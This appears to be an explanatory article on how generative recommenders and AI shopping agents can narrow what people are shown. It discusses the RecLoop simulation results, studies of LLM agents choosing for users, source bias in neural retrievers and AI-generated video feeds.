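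A generator can even remove a limit that a catalogue imposes. Someone who likes slow folk waltzes in a minor key will eventually run out of recorded ones and have to try something else. A generative recommender that only outputs the codes of existing items has the same limit. An assistant that composes music never runs out, so only the listener's boredom remains as a limit, and Wei and colleagues' equations don't include boredom. If people tire of a style as the model makes more of it, the collapsed end states may not last.

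Retraining on users' choices also can't create a new style. It multiplies each item's current share by some factor, so a style with a share of zero stays at zero, however much learners would have liked it. New styles have to come from reference data or changes the equations don't cover, such as users' own requests. A learner who asks for a banjo tune may get one even if the assistant would never have offered it. Real generators depend heavily on such requests, so they may narrow more slowly than the simulated ones, at least for people who already know what to ask for.

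## Generative recommenders and AI agents among the users

Generative recommenders produce item codes token by token, so one shift in behaviour can affect recommendations of many items at once. The recorded behaviour is also changing, because some of the "other users" may now be AI agents that shop, book and browse for people.

### Items that share a code

Developers first give every item a short sequence of code numbers, and similar items often start with the same ones. Suppose each guitar lesson has three numbers. The first might stand for folk, the second for fingerpicking and the third for a particular lesson, though an algorithm forms these groups and they need not match any named category. The chance of recommending a lesson is

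P(first) × P(second | first) × P(third | first two)

If these three chances are 30%, 20% and 10%, the lesson's chance is 0.6%. Suppose many learners open one popular folk lesson, and retraining raises the chance of the first number from 30% to 45%. If nothing else changes, the chance of the lesson in this example rises to 0.9%. Every other folk lesson also becomes 1.5 times as likely, including those nobody has opened, while every lesson outside folk becomes about a fifth less likely.

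Conventional recommenders can also carry a change in taste over to similar items, but they score each item separately. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* that each number in the code a generative recommender produces depends on the ones before it, so narrowing at the first number can restrict everything that follows. Shared codes might also increase variety by spreading attention from a popular item to its neighbours.

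### Fifteen rounds of retraining

To find out which effect is stronger, Yang and colleagues built a simulation called RecLoop from Amazon reviews of office products (4,905 users) and toys and games (19,412 users). The language model Qwen3-8B played each user, using a profile based on a real customer's history. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender showed every user five products, the language model picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the picks.

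They compared two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. The table gives the overlap between different users' lists, measured as Chaney and colleagues did. Two lists of five products that share one product score 0.11. Concentration is 0 if every product appears equally often and close to 1 if a few products fill nearly all the places.

| | Overlap at the end, office products | Overlap at the end, toys | Concentration, toys (first round → last) |
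|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 → 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 → 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 → 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 → 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing than conventional ones. The office results support this, since users' lists stayed more distinct and covered more categories. The results for toys are less clear. OneRec ended with the most overlap between users' lists of the four recommenders, and both generative recommenders ended with more concentrated recommendations than either conventional one. Their concentration rose little, partly because it was already above 0.9 in the first round. OneRec showed each toy user a wider range of fine-grained categories than at the start, even though it drew on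 fewer products overall.

Most of the narrowing happened in the early numbers of each code. For TIGER on office products, variety (measured by entropy) fell by 54% in the first number, 40% in the second and 13% in the third. The ten most common first numbers accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. Users still saw different products, but most of these therefore came from a few regions of the catalogue, which a count of distinct products could fail to show.

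Developers can build the codes from products' titles and descriptions or from who bought them. Purchase-based codes might narrow more, because they place popular products close together before the loop starts. TIGER's results on office products fit this pattern, as it ended up using substantially fewer distinct codes when they were purchase-based. For OneRec, the two kinds of code gave similar results on office products, and on toys the purchase-based codes lost less variety in their later numbers. Each setting was run only once, so these results are weak support for a general rule.

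Model size made a clearer difference, at least for toys. In the last round, the largest version of OneRec, with 3 billion parameters, still used 129, 241 and 233 of the 256 possible numbers in the three positions, while the smallest, with 0.5 billion, used 63, 119 and 70. The difference was weaker on office products, and all three versions are small compared with current language models.

### Can a language model stand in for a shopper?

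Yang and colleagues did not calibrate their simulated users against real behaviour, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how much real users' recommendations would narrow. The simulated users also had to pick something in every round, while real shoppers often buy nothing or leave.

Language models may also give too much weight to how a shop presents its products. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in a realistic online shop. According to the MIT Media Lab, the study ran more than 80,000 experiments on 17 agents, and product order, ratings, prices and small nudges largely determined what the agents chose. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) gave language models a decision task adapted from research on people. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than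 humans* that the models reacted to minor cues much more strongly than people do.

This matters for RecLoop because a recommender's list is ranked. If a simulated user mostly picks the first of five products, the new training data largely repeat the recommender's top prediction, and the loop looks stronger than it would with people. Comparing the four recommenders is safer than relying on the absolute figures, since all were tested with the same simulated users. But the comparison could still mislead if the language model's tendencies suit one type of recommender better than another.

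### When an agent makes the choice

The same weaknesses matter outside simulations when people let agents choose for them. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Basic B*** Effect* whether letting agents choose makes people's choices more alike, and whether it narrows each person's range.

Their first study used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans had followed, about 110,000 in all. For each person, the researchers made 50 pairs of these pages and asked GPT-4o to choose one page from each pair. They compared a generic agent, which had no information about the person, with a personalised agent, which was given the person's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. After the researchers dropped invalid answers, 42,003 of the 50,000 pairs remained.

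The researchers picked the "human" choice in each pair at random, because nobody had asked these people to choose between two pages they already followed. If asked, they might also have favoured the better-known page, so part of the measured effect could come from the act of choosing rather than from leaving the choice to AI.

A second experiment, with 348 participants, fixed this. Each participant browsed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 of each, for 12,097 choices in total. Agents based on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items from the same lists. This time the personalised agent worked from a summary of the participant's ChatGPT history.

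The table shows how the agents' choices differed from the comparison choices, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. Choices are distinctive if they are less popular with other people. The first study measures psychological variety by how much the personalities of followers differ from item to item, and the second measures it by comparing the items' content.

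| | Facebook pages, generic | Facebook pages, personalised | Films, books and podcasts, generic | Films, books and podcasts, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Psychological variety | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Generic agents favoured popular items in both studies. The effect was very large in the second, which is unsurprising because an agent that knows nothing about a person has little reason to choose an obscure film for them. In a simpler example from Salon (2025), ChatGPT recommended an ice cream flavour to each of 100 imaginary customers and chose one of the two most popular flavours 96 times.

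Personalised agents are more interesting because people would presumably prefer an agent that knows them. In the second experiment, these agents chose less popular items than the participants themselves did. They slightly reduced psychological variety in both studies, but reduced the variety of topics only in the first. Columbia Business School, summarising an earlier version of the research, writes that agents make people's choices both more similar to others' and less varied over time. The experiment with real choices instead suggests that personalisation preserves the differences between people but somewhat narrows the range of each person's choices.

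The agents' choices narrowed further when they picked one item at a time, or when they knew what the person had chosen in the same domain. RecLoop's simulated users did both, so some of the narrowing in that simulation may come from using agents in place of people. The human participants' choices were nearly the same whether the site ordered the items at random or by ChatGPT's prediction of their tastes, but they could browse all 150 items, while RecLoop's users saw only five.

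Most of the personalised agents were also no more likely to make unusual choices for participants with unusual tastes than for others. Agents that knew a participant's own choices in the same domain were better at matching how adventurous that person was, especially when they picked everything at once.

Delegating to agents doesn't always make people more alike. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them as buyers and sellers. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained themselves, and they varied with who had written the instructions. An agent may therefore preserve more of a person's individuality when that person tells it what to do than when it must infer their wishes from a profile.

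### Agents' choices in the log

Suppose again that 60 of 100 guitar learners prefer folk and 40 prefer blues. If 25 of them, 15 folk players and 10 blues players, leave the choice of lesson to an agent that always picks the more popular style, the log looks like this:

| | Folk | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| 75 learners who choose for themselves | 45 | 30 |
| 25 learners whose agent chooses | 25 | 0 |
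| What the log shows | 70 | 30 |

The assistant's next version will overestimate the demand for folk, although nobody's taste has changed. Ten blues players now have histories that look like those of folk players, so collaborative filtering will match them with the wrong people. When they next look for a lesson themselves, they will see more folk.

Personalised agents create a different error. If an agent learns from a person's record and then adds its own choices to it, each round can make the person's preferences look narrower than they are. Matz and colleagues did not test repeated rounds, so it is unclear how much the error would grow.

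Agents could also make the loop less stable. Suppose people's behaviour moves by 0.5 points for each point of prediction, as in the earlier guitar example, and agents' behaviour moves by 1.5 because they react more strongly to what the site puts first. If agents make a share a of the choices, the influence strength is

0.5 × (1 − a) + 1.5 × a = 0.5 + a

Once agents make half of the choices, this reaches 1, and retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle. These strengths are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for a service that people and agents share.

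Agents that can see one another's choices may converge without any recommender. ScienceAlert describes an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues in which AI agents saw only a stream of simple choices by other agents and came to agree. More capable models generally still agreed in larger groups, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so with 1,000 agents, the most the researchers tested. Shopping agents might herd in a similar way if a shop displays sales figures, though real products differ in quality and price.

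To remedy this, developers could record whether a person or an agent made each choice. They could then treat an agent's purchase as weak evidence of the person's taste until the person keeps the item, returns it or complains. Developers would have to recognise agents, which is difficult when an agent uses a customer's own account.

There is little public evidence on how well companies detect automated behaviour in their training data, and the closest comes from audits of social media. *The DSA's Blind Spot (2026)* describes auditors running bots that imitate people with particular interests and recording what a platform then recommends. Such audits have found problems such as amplified misinformation, so automated behaviour can evidently influence at least what the bot's own account sees. The audits don't show whether the platform later trains on the bot's clicks or filters them out. Researchers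 who reuse public logs also face the problem of detecting automated behaviour, as Qiu and colleagues did with WildChat.

### Do rankers favour machine-written text?

Agents also produce much of what recommenders and search engines rank. Research from 2024 found that neural search models often place machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a tendency known as source bias. Work from 2026 traces the bias mainly to training rather than to a fixed property of the models. If the bias were fixed, generated text would crowd out human writing wherever such models did the ranking.

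*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 search models on 14 datasets that contain both human-written and machine-written passages. Five of the models were trained mainly on examples that people had marked as relevant to a query, and all five favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Results for the other eight were mixed.

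The researchers then took three models that had not learned from such labels and trained them on MS MARCO, a standard collection of labelled search results. All three shifted towards machine-written text. For one of them, SimCSE, the share of human-written passages in the top five results, weighted towards higher places, fell from about 69% to 47%.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written text tends to share these features, so a model that learns to rank passages higher for them will favour machine-written passages even if it has never seen one. Balancing the features in the training data reduced the bias, as did removing the corresponding component from the finished model.

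Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also found mixed preferences before this kind of training and a consistent shift towards machine-written text after training on MS MARCO. However, they doubt that fluency explains much, because their measure of how predictable a text was to the search model itself agreed with relevance barely more often than chance. Huang and colleagues' correlations between predictability and ranking scores are also tiny (−0.02 to −0.03), so other features probably matter more.

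Xion and Nejdl found that training on machine-written passages produced a pronounced preference for them. If rankers promote generated text, and developers then train new rankers on what people find and click, the preference could reinforce itself. Neither study simulated that cycle.

The evidence on video is more mixed. *Generative Ghost* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested three video search models on a library of real videos and AI-generated counterparts. In one test, the model Frozen in Time ranked the matching generated video first for 24% of queries and the matching real one first for 7%. In another, InternVideo ranked the real one first for 27% of queries and the generated one first for 23%. The researchers made the generated videos from the real videos' captions and also used those captions as queries, which gave the generated videos an advantage. After they corrected for this,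 one of the three models showed no overall bias in the main tests.

When generated videos replaced 20% of the real ones in the training data, the model favoured generated videos much more than one trained only on real videos. The researchers' remedy overcorrected, and the resulting model never ranked a generated video first in any of the three reported tests.

Language models used as judges don't necessarily have this bias. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants (2025)* found that a model rating the relevance of search results did not strongly favour passages that AI had rewritten. Models can even favour text because it is labelled as human-written. In *The human-authorship halo (2025)*, AI models judging literary style chose AI-written text 34 percentage points more often when it was labelled as human-written than when it was labelled correctly, compared with 14 points for people.

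### Feeds of generated video

Platforms can also decide directly how far generated content spreads. In December 2026, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would limit the reach of unlabelled, realistic AI-generated content, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Creators can restore their reach by adding a label or asking for a review. Labelled AI content keeps its reach, so the rule targets deception rather than all generated content.

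Some feeds contain only AI-generated videos. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced one, made up of short clips that users can remix. OpenAI launched a similar app, Sora, soon afterwards. According to Fortune (2025), both recommend videos based on what people have already engaged with.

*The Sora feed philosophy (2026)*, OpenAI's account of its ranking, lists signals such as views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less of something. The system could also use a person's ChatGPT history unless they turned this off. OpenAI wrote that it designed the ranking to favour creating over passive scrolling, and that users could tell the algorithm what they were in the mood for. OpenAI doesn't say there how much each signal counted or what effect these choices had.

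Sora is no longer available to study because OpenAI closed it in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) had reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of computing power. Vibes has continued, and in early 2026 Meta was testing it as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico. Meta also reported that people made three times as much content in its AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today points out that the comparison is misleading, because Vibes did not exist a year earlier.

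Remixing could make the feedback loop in such a feed stronger than in an ordinary one. A like for a cat video can only help the ranking system promote cat videos, but a remix also adds another cat video to the pool. The supply of videos therefore follows viewers' choices even if the company never retrains its video generator on those choices. Neither company states in its description of its feed whether it does this retraining.
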